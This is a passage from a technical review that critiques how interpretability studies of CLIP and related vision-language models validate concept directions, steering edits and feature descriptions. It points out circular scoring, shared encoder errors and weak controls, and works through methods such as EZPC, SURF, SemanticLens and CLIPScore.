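Now suppose the researcher tests the highest-scoring of the 10,000 words by projecting it out. The image's score for that word falls from 0.17 to 0. Projecting out a word picked at random changes that word's score by about 0.035, up or down, and by zero on average. This looks like a strong effect with a proper control, although every vector was random. The researcher has repeated the selection step of double dipping, selecting directions instead of voxels.

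The same holds for the stripe study. Among 49,152 random directions in 512 dimensions, the twenty closest to "striped" would have cosines of roughly 0.15 to 0.19 with it. Because these cosines are positive, removing those directions would lower the "striped" score.

The calculation assumes that directions are spread evenly, but CLIP's are not. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* reports that in one version of CLIP, the text vectors of different concepts have an average cosine of 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Researchers therefore have to measure the score that arises by chance in the specific space they are using.

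### Two scorers with the same errors

A cautious researcher might check the result with a second encoder. How much this helps depends on whether the two encoders make the same mistakes. Let g be the true amount of a concept in an image, and let each score be g plus an error:

S₁ = g + e₁ and S₂ = g + e₂

Suppose g and both errors have variance 1, and the errors are unrelated to g. If the errors correlate at r, the scores correlate at (1 + r)/2.

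| Scorers | Correlation of the errors | Correlation of the scores | Correlation of each score with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Partly shared errors | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| The same encoder twice | 1 | 1.0 | 0.71 |

Agreement doubles from the top row to the bottom, while accuracy stays the same. When the correlation is 0.8, the concept accounts for 50% of the variance in each score, but anyone who assumes the errors are independent will infer 80%.

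When two encoders share errors, selecting images by one encoder's score also biases the other's score. If the errors are jointly normal with equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, images whose first score is one unit too high will have a second score that is on average 0.6 units too high. Two encoders might easily share errors if both learned from captions in which stripes and zebras appear together.

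### Subtracting the largest terms from a sum

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* contains a published test that combines editing with selecting. Its method, EZPC, starts from 4,751 phrases that GPT-3 wrote about the ImageNet classes. CLIP encodes each phrase, and the resulting vectors become the columns of a matrix A. Training then adjusts A so that the columns stay near the original phrase vectors while the new class scores match CLIP's. For an image vector v and a class vector t, the score is

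f = s₁ + s₂ + … + s₄₇₅₁, where sⱼ = (v · Aⱼ)(t · Aⱼ)

A term is large when the image and the class name both point strongly along the concept's direction. EZPC shows the user the ten concepts with the largest terms.

When the researchers subtract the n largest terms to test whether these concepts matter, f drops by the sum of those terms. The results below are for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The third column follows from the second by subtraction and division.

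| Terms removed | Average drop | Average size of the newly removed terms | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0306 | 0.0306 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.0816 | 0.0255 | 9.9% |
| 5 | 0.1263 | 0.0224 | 13.2% |
| 10 | 0.2256 | 0.0199 | 16.9% |

The drop has to grow as long as the next term is positive, and it has to grow more slowly each time because the ranking puts the largest terms first. The third column shows this pattern. The researchers take the steady growth as confirmation that the concepts are causally involved, but it follows from the terms being positive.

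The paper then compares removing the top ten concepts, which changed 845 of 5,000 predictions, with removing ten random ones, which changed 70. The ranking again explains much of the difference. On average, ten random terms out of 4,751 make up about 0.2% of the score, so removing them can hardly matter. Drawing 4,751 numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of zero produces a similar contrast without any images. The ten largest will add up to about 32 standard deviations, while ten random ones will add up to zero, give or take about 3.

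The share of changed predictions is a somewhat better measure than the drop, because a prediction changes only if another class overtakes the predicted one. The paper does not specify whether the rival classes lose terms too, but they probably do. CLIP's cosines between images and class names are seldom much above 0.3, so subtracting 0.2256 from the predicted class's score alone should have changed far more than 16.9% of the predictions. That figure also counts somewhat against EZPC's explanations, because about five predictions in six stayed the same when all ten concepts that EZPC would have shown as the explanation were removed.

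### How far the causal reading goes

It is reasonable to read these results causally, because EZPC classifies images by adding up the terms. Each term therefore contributes to EZPC's prediction, and the researchers are right to call the explanation faithful "by construction". Knowing which terms to remove to change a decision is useful to someone who uses EZPC as a classifier.

The researchers go further and conclude that CLIP itself causally uses these directions. They argue that if the concept scores merely reflected correlations, removing random concepts would have had a similar effect. The conclusion does not follow, because a concept that is only correlated with a class can have a large term. One of EZPC's top concepts for a picture of the sea was "a hammock", though the researchers note that the picture contained no hammock. Subtracting the term for "a hammock" lowers the score for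 "sea", just as subtracting the term for "a beach" does.

CLIP also never computes the terms. Its own score is v · t, and the subtraction happens after both encoders have finished, so no activation inside CLIP changes. The total doesn't determine the terms either. In matrix form, EZPC's score is vAAᵀtᵀ. Multiplying A by any rotation R of the concept space leaves AAᵀ unchanged, because RRᵀ is the identity matrix. Every image then gets the same class scores as before, but each column of A is now a blend of thousands of phrases. Subtracting the largest blended terms would also produce a drop that grows with n and exceeds the drop for random terms.

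The columns are tied to their names by the part of the training that keeps them near the phrase vectors. The paper reports an average cosine of 0.651 between a trained column and its own phrase, and treats this as evidence that the columns keep their meaning. But the average cosine between two different phrases was 0.692, so a column is typically no closer to its own phrase than one phrase is to another. The names may still be right, because if training moved all the columns in a common direction, each could remain closer to its own phrase than to any other. The paper does not give the average cosine between a column and the other phrases, which would help settle this.

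The method could have failed several of the paper's other tests. With the untrained phrase vectors as A, accuracy was 1.3% on the classes seen in training and 0% on the rest. After training on ImageNet-100, the method identified bird species in CUB with 46.1% accuracy, compared with 47.1% for CLIP. Its top answer matched CLIP's on 92.9% of ImageNet-100 images but on only 72.4% with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so with the full set, an explanation of EZPC's answer will often not explain CLIP's. These comparisons are good evidence that the trained matrix preserves most of what CLIP needs to classify images.

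These results are weaker evidence about the particular concepts. EZPC trained with a random 1,000 of the 4,751 phrases still had 89.1% agreement with CLIP on ImageNet-100, which suggests that almost any large and varied set of directions is enough for high agreement.

One test does give evidence about a direction's name, and its result was not guaranteed, because it uses the bird outlines that come with the CUB dataset. For pictures of the indigo bunting, the image patch that responded most to "a blue-gray body" lay on the bird 96.7% of the time, against 1.7% for "a red face". But the researchers picked both phrases by hand for a single species, and a direction that represented only "bird" would also have passed. A harder test would have applied "a blue-gray body" to birds of other colours.

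### What an intervention does support

Interventions are still the usual way to find out whether a network uses something. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to set out what interventions can establish. The scheme has three levels, which Pearl calls the rungs of a ladder, and evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Their running example is refusal, in which a language model declines a harmful request.

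| Rung | Question | A positive result supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations accompany refusals? | One can predict refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusals? | The change alters refusals under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt |
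| Counterfactual | For a prompt that the model obeyed, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal on that occasion | The same change works for other prompts |

The counterfactual rung is the hardest to reach. A researcher has to infer what else determined a particular output and hold it fixed while changing one thing, which requires a model of how the network's parts depend on one another. Joshi and colleagues think most counterfactual claims in interpretability rest on evidence from ordinary interventions.

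On this scheme, the stripe study is a true intervention, and it supports the narrow claim about CLIP's own geometry. Moving up the ladder would not remove the circularity, because the rungs concern how a result comes about, and the researcher chooses separately what to measure. Even a perfect counterfactual about CLIP's "striped" score would still be about CLIP's score. The EZPC test is also an intervention, but it intervenes on EZPC's sum rather than on CLIP.

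Joshi and colleagues caution that even when the outcome measure is sound, the effect may come from the procedure, such as the strength or location of the edit. In the steering formula above, for instance, α alone can bring the score close to 1. They also caution that changing the output does not show that the component is necessary or the only one that would work, since other routes through the network may have the same effect. For a steering vector, they would want evidence that it works on new kinds of data, has a specific effect, and ideally combines with other interventions as the theory predicts.

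Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* that different edits to a model can have the same effect. They edited the activations of four language models to make them write about ten topics, such as coffee or yoga, and checked whether the topic's name appeared in the text. These edits could fail, and many did. Success varied across topics and models, strong edits made the text repetitive, and asking the model to write about the topic worked better. Probes that identified the topics with 100% accuracy were poor at steering. Edits with SAE features and edits with directions from the model's output vocabulary were nearly at right angles, even when both worked. Success is therefore weak evidence that either direction was the model's own representation of coffee.

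The directions from the output vocabulary generally did best. This is consistent with how edits change the output, because those directions come from the same matrix that converts the model's final activations into word scores. Even when the outcome is generated text, a method can have an advantage if its directions and its score come from the same source.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often claims go beyond the evidence. In 53.5% of them, the wording could suggest a higher rung than the method reached, typically because the paper treated an intervention as evidence that a component "encodes" something or is "the circuit". Excluding conventional phrases lowers the figure to 47%. These percentages describe wording and do not mean that half the findings are wrong. Language models classified the claims, with limited human checking, and seven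 models agreed only moderately on the size of the gaps. The researchers treat this agreement as a check on consistency, not correctness, because the models learned from overlapping texts and may share biases.

### Deletion tests and an alternative

Many studies delete a model's concepts in order of importance and treat rapid damage as a sign that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computes. Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that such tests do not properly measure faithfulness. One reason is that nobody knows how to delete exactly one concept. Setting it to zero may leave part of it behind or disturb other concepts. They also object that deletion can produce activations unlike those from any real input, and a network's behaviour on such activations may reveal little about how it normally works.

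The second objection also applies to the steering example. A cosine of 0.61 is far above the averages that Kazmierczak and colleagues measured for CLIP's concept scores, which were all below 0.20. Subtracting a term from a sum cannot produce strange behaviour, so EZPC's test avoids this difficulty, but only because its result was predictable from the start. Editing an earlier layer makes failure possible, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the effect reflects the concept or an unnatural input.

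Kumar and Ahuja support their objections with earlier work on methods that score the importance of pixels and other inputs. They do no experiments of their own on deletion tests, so they give good reasons to doubt the tests but don't show how often the results are misleading.

Their alternative, SURF, deletes nothing. It tries to recompute the model's output from the explanation alone, using a deliberately simple rule. For each class, it multiplies the strength of every concept by the importance that the explanation assigns to it, and adds up the results. It then compares these scores with the model's real scores for all classes, not just the winner. One of its two error measures compares probabilities:

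error = ½ (|p₁ − p̂₁| + |p₂ − p̂₂| + …), averaged over the images

Here p is the model's probability for a class and p̂ is the probability recomputed from the explanation. The error is 0 for a perfect match and at most 1. The other measure is the average absolute difference between the raw scores.

Kumar and Ahuja tested the measure on explanations they had built so that their relative quality was known in advance. The perfect explanation consisted of the network's own final-layer weights. They then randomized the importances, and finally the concepts as well. A sound measure should give no error for the perfect explanation and more error with each step. The table shows the error in the probabilities for SURF and two earlier measures.

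| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE-Eval | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| C-SHAP-Eval | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE-Eval gave random importances a perfect score because its calculation never uses the importances. C-SHAP-Eval rated the random explanation far above the perfect one. It trains a small extra network to turn concepts back into activations, and this network can probably learn to make up for a bad explanation. SURF ranked the three explanations correctly, but its zero for the perfect one was guaranteed because its rule has the same form as the final layer, so only its results for the two explanations with random parts are informative.

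Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that discover concepts without human labels, allowing each five concepts per class. On an object-recognition task with the same network, SAEs did best with an error of 0.195, which means about a fifth of the probability was still on the wrong classes. Two well-known methods, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP, had errors of 0.878 and 0.882, about the same as the fully random explanation. By SURF's measures, HU-MCD was ahead of its predecessor MCD only when both used few concepts, whereas a published deletion test had found HU-MCD more faithful.

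Some of these verdicts may be too harsh, depending on the purpose. When SURF recomputed the class scores from CRAFT's explanations, the top class matched the network's on 90.6% of the images, and a user who only wants to know why that class won may not care about the other probabilities. SURF also works only for the final layer, because its simple rule cannot replace the non-linear layers that follow an earlier one.

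EZPC would probably do well on a test of this kind, since its sum over all 4,751 concepts gives a class ranking on ImageNet-100 that correlates with CLIP's at 0.994. But the user sees only ten of those concepts, so a stricter test would recompute the class scores from those ten alone. Like the accuracy test of TextSpan's descriptions, it still wouldn't test the names.

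## Scoring features and steered outputs in the encoder's own space

SURF and the deletion tests compare one set of class scores with another, so they don't depend on what a concept means. Meaning does matter when researchers ask whether a feature stands for one recognisable thing, or whether steering has produced what they intended. People could answer both questions, but a dictionary of 49,152 features is too large to show to volunteers. Researchers therefore often compute the answers with an encoder, often CLIP.

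### Clarity scores

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, represent each neuron of a network as a vector in the space of a second model. SemanticLens finds the images that activate the neuron most, crops them to the relevant part, encodes the crops with the second model and averages the resulting vectors. Thirty images were enough for a stable average. A user can type "watermark" and get the neurons whose averages are closest to that word's vector.

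The clarity score uses the same encoded images but measures how much they resemble one another. For n images with vectors v₁ to vₙ, it is the average cosine over all pairs:

clarity = [sum of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all i ≠ j] / [n(n − 1)]

The score is 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction. If the images have nothing in common, it equals the encoder's average cosine similarity for two unrelated photographs, which may be well above zero.

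When the encoder is CLIP, a neuron gets a high clarity score if CLIP places its top images close together. Suppose two photographs of the same kind of object have a cosine of 0.8 in CLIP's space, and two of different kinds have a cosine of 0.5 (both numbers are invented). A neuron whose thirty top images all show zebras has a clarity of 0.80. A neuron that responds to stripes wherever they occur is a better stripe detector, but its top images might be ten zebras, ten shirts and ten barcodes, which would give it a clarity of 0.59.

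SemanticLens also scores polysemanticity, the tendency of a neuron to respond to several unrelated things. It splits a neuron's images into two clusters, adds up the vectors in each, and subtracts the cosine between the two sums from 1. With the same invented numbers, the zebra neuron scores about 0.02. The stripe neuron scores about 0.32 if the zebras form one cluster and the shirts and barcodes the other, so it appears polysemantic even though it responds to a single concept, stripes.

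Dreyer and colleagues want clarity to measure how easily a person could grasp the common theme in a concept's images, so they intend it to be low when the concept is abstract and the images look unrelated at first. By that standard, the stripe neuron's lower score is appropriate. It would be a mistake, though, to treat clarity as a measure of whether a neuron has a single function. The researchers make a similar point about redundancy, which they also measure with cosines. The stripes of a zebra and of a striped boarfish are alike in meaning, but a network that tells the two animals apart may use them quite differently.

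In their main experiments, the neurons belong to a ResNet image classifier and the encoder is a version of CLIP, so the model being studied doesn't score itself. The measurement is more circular when the features come from an SAE trained on CLIP's own image vectors. If each of a feature's top images has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature's direction, and the images otherwise have nothing in common, their clarity is 0.6², or 0.36, because they share that direction. Selecting the top images can produce some clarity even for a random direction, though perhaps not much. In 512 dimensions, the top 30 of 1.2 million evenly spread vectors would have an average cosine of about 0.19 with a random direction, which gives a clarity of only 0.04. But photographs form clusters in CLIP's space, and a random direction that happens to point towards a cluster could get a far higher score.

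### Why researchers choose a particular encoder

Dreyer and colleagues value CLIP-type models because the text encoder lets users search for neurons and label them in words. Clarity needs no text, so it can also be computed with an encoder trained only on images, such as DINOv2. In user studies testing how well the computed measures match human judgement, more than 218 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged sets of ImageNet images. Their judgements correlated with the computed scores at above 0.74. When the researchers compared DINOv2 and three versions of CLIP on measuring the similarity of two concepts, the newer, stronger versions of CLIP agreed better with people.

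This evidence comes from outside the encoder and is a good reason to use CLIP to estimate human impressions. But a correlation of 0.74 leaves about 45% of the variance unexplained, and people and CLIP may well differ on stripes on unrelated objects. Like the ratings of SpLiCE's word lists, the judgements also cannot show what the network uses a neuron for.

The researchers suggest using the scores to choose training methods without expensive user studies. In their tests, a penalty that keeps most neurons inactive improved every measure. But developers who repeatedly pick the training method with the best CLIP clarity may end up with networks whose neurons follow CLIP's categories. The original user studies would not show whether people still found those neurons clearer.

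The main alternative to scoring with an encoder is to use human annotations. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learn concept directions without labels, then use Network Dissection to check how well each direction picks out regions that people have annotated. They call this evaluation best-effort because their method may find concepts that nobody has annotated, and these would count against it. An encoder can score any set of images, but nobody has checked most of those scores against human judgement.

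### Steering CLIP and reading its zero-shot output

Researchers usually measure the effect of steering an SAE feature in CLIP by the change in CLIP's zero-shot output. In the experiments of Joseph and colleagues, no fact about the photograph could have shown that a shift towards "dragon" was wrong. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, also steer CLIP with an SAE, but they count how many images CLIP then classifies correctly, using the labels of ordinary datasets to decide which answers are right.

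Their method, VS2, rewrites an image's activation x as a sum of its strongest SAE features, multiplies all of them by a factor γ above 1, and turns both the original and the amplified features back into activations. It adds the difference, multiplied by a strength λ, to x and rescales the result to x's original length. Before rescaling, the result is

x + α(x − b) + αε, where α = λ(γ − 1)

Here b is approximately the average activation over the training images, and ε is the SAE's error in reproducing x. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that VS2 moves each image away from the average image, which emphasises what makes it distinctive.

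The formula also limits what a gain in accuracy can show about the features. With a perfect SAE, ε is zero and the features drop out altogether, so one could get the same result by subtracting the average, without an SAE. If the edit is made to the final image vector, the score for a class with text vector t becomes

(1 + α)(x · t) − α(b · t) + α(ε · t)

Classes whose name embeddings are close to the average image embedding lose the most. Better accuracy may therefore mean that plain CLIP favours these classes too much, and it is weak evidence that any feature represents stripes or beaks.

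A second, more selective method, VS2++, retrieves images similar to the one it is classifying and sorts them by whether they share its class. It then steers towards the features of the same-class images and away from those of the others. In one version, CLIP supplies the labels for the sorting, including its guess for the image being classified. The other version uses the true labels, which a user would not normally have, so the researchers treat it as an upper bound. The table gives the accuracies in per cent for one CLIP model.

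| Dataset | Plain CLIP | VS2 | VS2++ with CLIP's labels | VS2++ with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.07 | 64.52 | 77.11 | 81.95 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.76 | 52.69 | 52.81 | 58.84 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.64 | 58.14 | 72.12 | 73.27 |

On two of the datasets, CLIP's labels work almost as well as the true ones. On the bird dataset, using CLIP's labels cuts the gain over plain CLIP from 7.08 points to 1.05, probably because CLIP gets nearly half of the species wrong and VS2++ then steers some images further towards the wrong bird. The drop is visible only because the final score uses true labels. Steering towards a wrong guess would have counted as a success if the score had measured how confident CLIP became, or how often the steered image agreed with CLIP's first guess.

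### Steering an image generator and scoring the picture

Text-to-image generators allow a different kind of test because steering them produces a picture that anyone can look at. In a latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which guide a second network as it gradually turns random noise into an image. Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) note in *CRCE* that the text encoder is typically CLIP's. A researcher who scores the pictures with CLIP may therefore be using its image encoder to judge a generator guided by its text encoder.

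Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained an SAE on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion and strengthened one feature at a time. They named each feature by asking Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images, for keywords describing the difference between pictures made with and without steering. The names included "elderly", "neon" and "blonde hair". The researchers then checked the names with CLIP, which had not supplied them, by comparing the pictures with the original prompt and with the same prompt plus the feature's name.

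| Picture | Text | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Not steered | Original prompt | 0.264 |
| Steered | Original prompt | 0.216 |
| Steered | Original prompt plus the feature's name | 0.228 |

The steered pictures match the longer prompt better than they match the original prompt. The difference of 0.012 is highly significant over 100 pairs of prompts and names, and Olson and colleagues conclude that the features are meaningful directions for controlling the generator. But the table has no row for the unsteered picture with the longer prompt. If that similarity were 0.276, adding the name would have raised the score by 0.012 with or without steering. Adding a name that doesn't fit the picture would more often lower the score, so steering probably contributed something, but we can't tell how much from these figures. Steering also reduced the match with the original prompt by 0.048, four times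 the gain from adding the name. Some of that fall is expected when a picture changes, but the pictures may also have lost things the prompt asked for.

Arithmetic alone did not guarantee this success, because an image generator lies between the edit and the score. But using the same encoder for both can still hide an error in what a vector represents. Suppose CLIP's vector for "elderly" mostly reflects grey hair. A generator trained to produce images from CLIP's text vectors might respond to the edit by adding grey hair to a young face, and CLIP's image encoder might then score the picture as "elderly", though a person would see that the face is young.

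### What CLIPScore measures

CLIPScore, a standard measurement of this kind, is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of a picture and its caption, multiplied by 100.

In *RA-ClipScore*, Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026) trace two of CLIPScore's weaknesses to how CLIP works. In training, captions compete to match an image, which suits whole captions but not attributes, because one face can have both glasses and a smile. CLIPScore calculates each cosine separately, but the vectors still come from this competitive training. The score can also be insensitive to small details, because CLIP represents the whole image with a single vector and discards the patch vectors.

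An earlier attempt to score attributes separately, Heterogeneous CLIPScore, subtracts the average image vector from the image and the average attribute vector from each attribute before taking the cosine. Lu and colleagues show that this fails with only two attributes. If their vectors are p and q, the average is (p + q)/2, and subtracting it leaves (p − q)/2 for the first and (q − p)/2 for the second. These point in opposite directions, so a face that scores 20 for "smiling" must score −20 for "eyeglasses", even if the person is smiling and wearing glasses. With more attributes the dependence is less strict, but they found that removing a single attribute could still change the scores drastically.

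Their own measure, RA-CLIPScore, compares each patch with two sentences, one stating that the attribute is present and the other that it is absent, and combines the results with those for the whole image. They tested it on 20 facial attributes, using annotated photographs of faces mixed with pictures of furniture. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between the average scores for images with and without an attribute.

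| Attributes | CLIPScore | RA-CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| 11 global ones, such as gender | 0.83 | 1.13 |
| 5 local ones, such as eyeglasses | 1.47 | 2.03 |
| 4 others, such as smiling | 0.80 | 0.92 |

If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a separation of 0.83 means that an image with the attribute outscores one without it about 72% of the time. The new measure raises this to about 79%. CLIPScore does better on local attributes than on global ones, so the single image vector keeps some small details. In a separate classification test, accuracy rose only from 79.44% to 79.75%. The two weaknesses seem real, but correcting for them leaves many of CLIP's errors.

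Lu and colleagues keep CLIP as the encoder so that their results can be compared with earlier measures. They acknowledge that it has difficulty with counting, negation and descriptions that combine several objects. A high CLIPScore is therefore weak evidence that an edit produced exactly three dogs, or a dog without a collar. They also mention that many image generators contain CLIP. Using CLIP to score those generators increases the risk that the generator and the score share the same errors.

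### A dog closer to a cat than to a service dog

Xue and colleagues reject CLIP's distances as a guide to meaning. They study concept erasure, which changes an image generator so that it can no longer draw a given concept, such as dogs. The generator should also lose guide dogs and service dogs but keep cats. They measured the distance from "dog" to several other phrases in CLIP's text space. The last column assumes the vectors have length 1, so a distance d corresponds to a cosine of 1 − d²/2.

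| Phrase | Distance from "dog" | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.419 | 0.91 |
| Pig | 0.466 | 0.89 |
| Service dog | 0.533 | 0.86 |
| Guide dog | 0.539 | 0.85 |

Any circle around "dog" that includes "service dog" therefore also includes "cat" and "pig". These are distances between texts, which CLIP's training never compares directly, and part of the difference may come from comparing one word with two. They show that a vector's nearest neighbours in CLIP's space can be a poor guide to which phrases name the same thing, but not that CLIP would score a photograph of a service dog as a cat.

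An experiment in the same paper suggests that the problem has practical consequences. Xue and colleagues trained one version of their method on random points from a sphere around the target in CLIP's space, and another on lists of related and unrelated phrases from a language model. The erased object was still recognisable in 26.67% of pictures with the sphere and 1.25% with the lists. For related phrases not used in training, it was recognisable in 62.40% with the sphere and 26.31% with the lists. The lists were slightly worse at preserving other objects, which remained recognisable in 79.56% of pictures, compared with 84.84% for the sphere.

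For these figures, the team had Qwen2-VL, another language model that accepts images, answer yes or no to whether a picture showed the concept. They did not use CLIPScore because they doubted that it tracks meaning. Their test has a smaller circularity of its own, since a language model wrote both the training phrases and the test phrases, which gives the list-based version an advantage. The rate of yes answers also needs to be compared with the rate before erasure. For indirect descriptions of celebrities, that earlier rate was only 17.94%, either because the generator did not draw the right person or because Qwen2-VL did not recognise them. The low rate of 1.29% after erasure is therefore less impressive than it looks.

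### A concept model without CLIP

CLIP can also be removed from the method. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) object that a concept bottleneck model that gets its concept scores from CLIP explains a classifier through CLIP's measure of similarity. Using CLIP may also give the classifier weaknesses that only CLIP had, such as susceptibility to words written in an image.

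They use a text encoder that was not trained with images. A small network learns to map the classifier's image vectors into the text encoder's space, so that the similarities between an image and the class names reproduce the classifier's own probabilities. They can then compare the mapped image with any word. For the concepts, they use 20,000 common English words and remove those too close to the class names. The mapping lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 points across the classifiers they tested, and the finished models did better than earlier ones built with CLIP.

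Training uses only the class names, so the score for any other word depends on how the text encoder relates that word to the classes. Sammani and colleagues give the example of "goldfish", which has neighbours such as "freshwater", "fins" and "orange". A photograph of a white goldfish might therefore score highly on "orange". The text encoder, which has never processed an image, now determines what the concepts mean instead of CLIP.

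Accuracy does not settle whether the concepts are right either. If f is the mapped image vector, u the vector for a class name and c the vector for a concept, the class score is

the sum of (f · c)(c · u) over all the concepts

This has the same form as EZPC's score, and the text encoder affects both factors. Sammani and colleagues observe that the sum equals the original class score if CᵀC is the identity, where the rows of C are the concept vectors. But 20,000 random vectors in a few hundred dimensions also make CᵀC close to a multiple of the identity. A bottleneck made of random directions labeled with English words would therefore probably classify images about as well as the mapped classifier.

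### What practitioners trust

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers as they used a version of SemanticLens to investigate errors in CLIP. The tool splits an image's CLIP vector into SAE features and names each feature by comparing the average vector of its top images with CLIP's text vectors. It also estimates how much each feature contributes to the prediction. Users can then weaken or strengthen a feature and run the prediction again. CLIP is therefore the model under study, and it also supplies the feature names and produces the new prediction.

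Each participant worked on two problems. In one, a typographic attack caused CLIP to misclassify an object. In the other, replacing a man with a woman in a picture shifted CLIP's prediction towards a lower-status job. Participants first saw only the features and their contributions, and later got the steering controls. Six of the eight based their trust mostly on how the model responded to steering, rather than on the plausibility of an explanation alone. Seven worked mainly by suppressing features.

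They had good reason to value the model's response over a plausible name, because a feature can have a sensible name and no effect on the prediction. But some of the response may follow from how the tool ranks features. It calculates a feature's contribution by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the class score changes with that activation. If the score is a simple inner product, switching the feature off lowers the score by exactly this amount, so a user who suppresses the top feature is mostly confirming the tool's arithmetic. The new prediction still shows whether the change was large enough to alter the answer, but it cannot show that a feature called "woman" represents women.

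The tool did give participants one fact from outside CLIP, the true label of each picture. All eight corrected both errors, even when they had not worked out what the error was or which feature was responsible. A corrected prediction is therefore weak evidence that the user has understood the cause. The study is small, only one participant had used steering before, and practice may explain part of the change between the two phases, as Labarta and colleagues acknowledge. Participants warned that suppressing a feature might have side effects and that a correction to one image might not carry over to others.

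Dreyer and colleagues found a limit of this kind when they tried to correct a whole model. They used a CLIP model trained on skin images to find neurons in a melanoma-detection network that respond to misleading cues such as rulers, plasters and reddened skin. Removing 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output raised accuracy on melanoma images without such cues from 71.4% to 72.8%. But when they artificially added the cues to test images, the network without those neurons was still highly sensitive to them. Adding a red tint still reduced its accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20%. Only retraining the network on altered images made it much less sensitive.

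## Models that describe their own features in words

Most of the methods described so far name a feature by choosing the closest entry in a list of words. A language model can write its own description, so it isn't limited to a list. Some researchers therefore ask a model to describe its own activations, which means the model being studied also produces the explanation. Whether this is circular depends on who checks the description and what they check it against.

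### Asking a model what it sees in a blank image

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 and InternVL3, two vision-language models in which an image encoder passes its vectors to a language model. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on a middle layer of each encoder. To explain a feature, they gave the encoder a plain white image, added the feature's direction, multiplied by a fixed strength, to the activations at every position in the image, and ran the remaining layers as usual. They then told the language model that the image highlighted some visual element and asked for a one-sentence description.

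The usual method, Top-k, needs no steering. It shows the language model the five images that activate the feature most, either with the inactive parts masked or with a heat map over the active parts. Ferrando and colleagues also tried combining Top-k with steering by adding the feature's direction while the encoder processes the five images.

They scored the descriptions in four ways:

| Score | What it measures | What computes it |
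|---|---|---|
| IoU | Overlap between the image regions that fit the description and those where the feature is active | SAM 2, a model that outlines objects, and the feature's own activation |
| CLIP score | Cosine between the description and the active regions of the feature's top images | CLIP |
| Synthetic activation | Average strength of the feature on pictures generated from the description | Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the feature's own activation |
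| AUROC | Probability that a generated picture activates the feature more than a random photograph | Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the feature's own activation |

AUROC separates the methods most clearly. In the table below, the lower figure in each range is for masks and the higher figure is for heat maps.

| Method | Gemma 3, middle layer | Gemma 3, later layer | InternVL3, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
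| Steering alone | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.655 |
| Top images | 0.723 to 0.791 | 0.782 to 0.857 | 0.768 to 0.775 |
| Both | 0.788 to 0.838 | 0.810 to 0.908 | 0.823 to 0.833 |

With steering alone, a picture generated from the description scores higher than a random photograph about two-thirds of the time. This is well above chance but worse than looking at the top images (Top-k). On IoU, steering alone matches Top-k in Gemma 3's middle layer, at 0.211, and exceeds it in the later layer.

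### Which of the four scores leave the circle

Gemma 3's language model writes the descriptions but computes none of the four scores, so a description can't pass on that model's judgment alone. Three of the scores use the feature's own activation. This is mostly not circular, because a description is a claim about what activates the feature, and testing it requires measuring that activation. The pictures provide the outside check. If the language model writes "stripes" for a feature that responds to water, pictures of stripes will leave the feature inactive and the score will be low.

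AUROC also tests a different property of the feature from the one used to produce the description. The description comes from steering, which shows how the feature affects later layers, while AUROC depends on which images activate the feature. The two are not mathematically guaranteed to agree.

The CLIP score is the weakest of the four. Gemma 3's encoder is a version of SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learned from matching images with captions. CLIP is a held-out encoder because its weights are different, but its similar training means it may share SigLIP's errors. The score also barely distinguishes good descriptions from bad ones. On Gemma 3's middle layer, all three methods score between 0.186 and 0.193. In a smaller test, descriptions produced by adding random vectors of the same length still scored 0.179, although their AUROC fell to 0.439.

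Stable Diffusion may also share ancestry with the encoder, since image generators of this kind typically interpret prompts with a CLIP text encoder. Suppose a feature responds to African grassland and the language model describes it as "black and white stripes". If the generator tends to draw the stripes on a zebra standing in grassland, the feature will be active and the wrong description will get a high score. Comparing the generated pictures with random photographs makes this worse, because almost any picture of the savannah will activate the feature more strongly than a random photograph. Pictures of striped shirts and of grassland without zebras would be a harder test. SAM 2 is used for a different task from CLIP, so IoU probably has less in common with the encoder, though SAM 2 can still make mistakes in finding what the description names.

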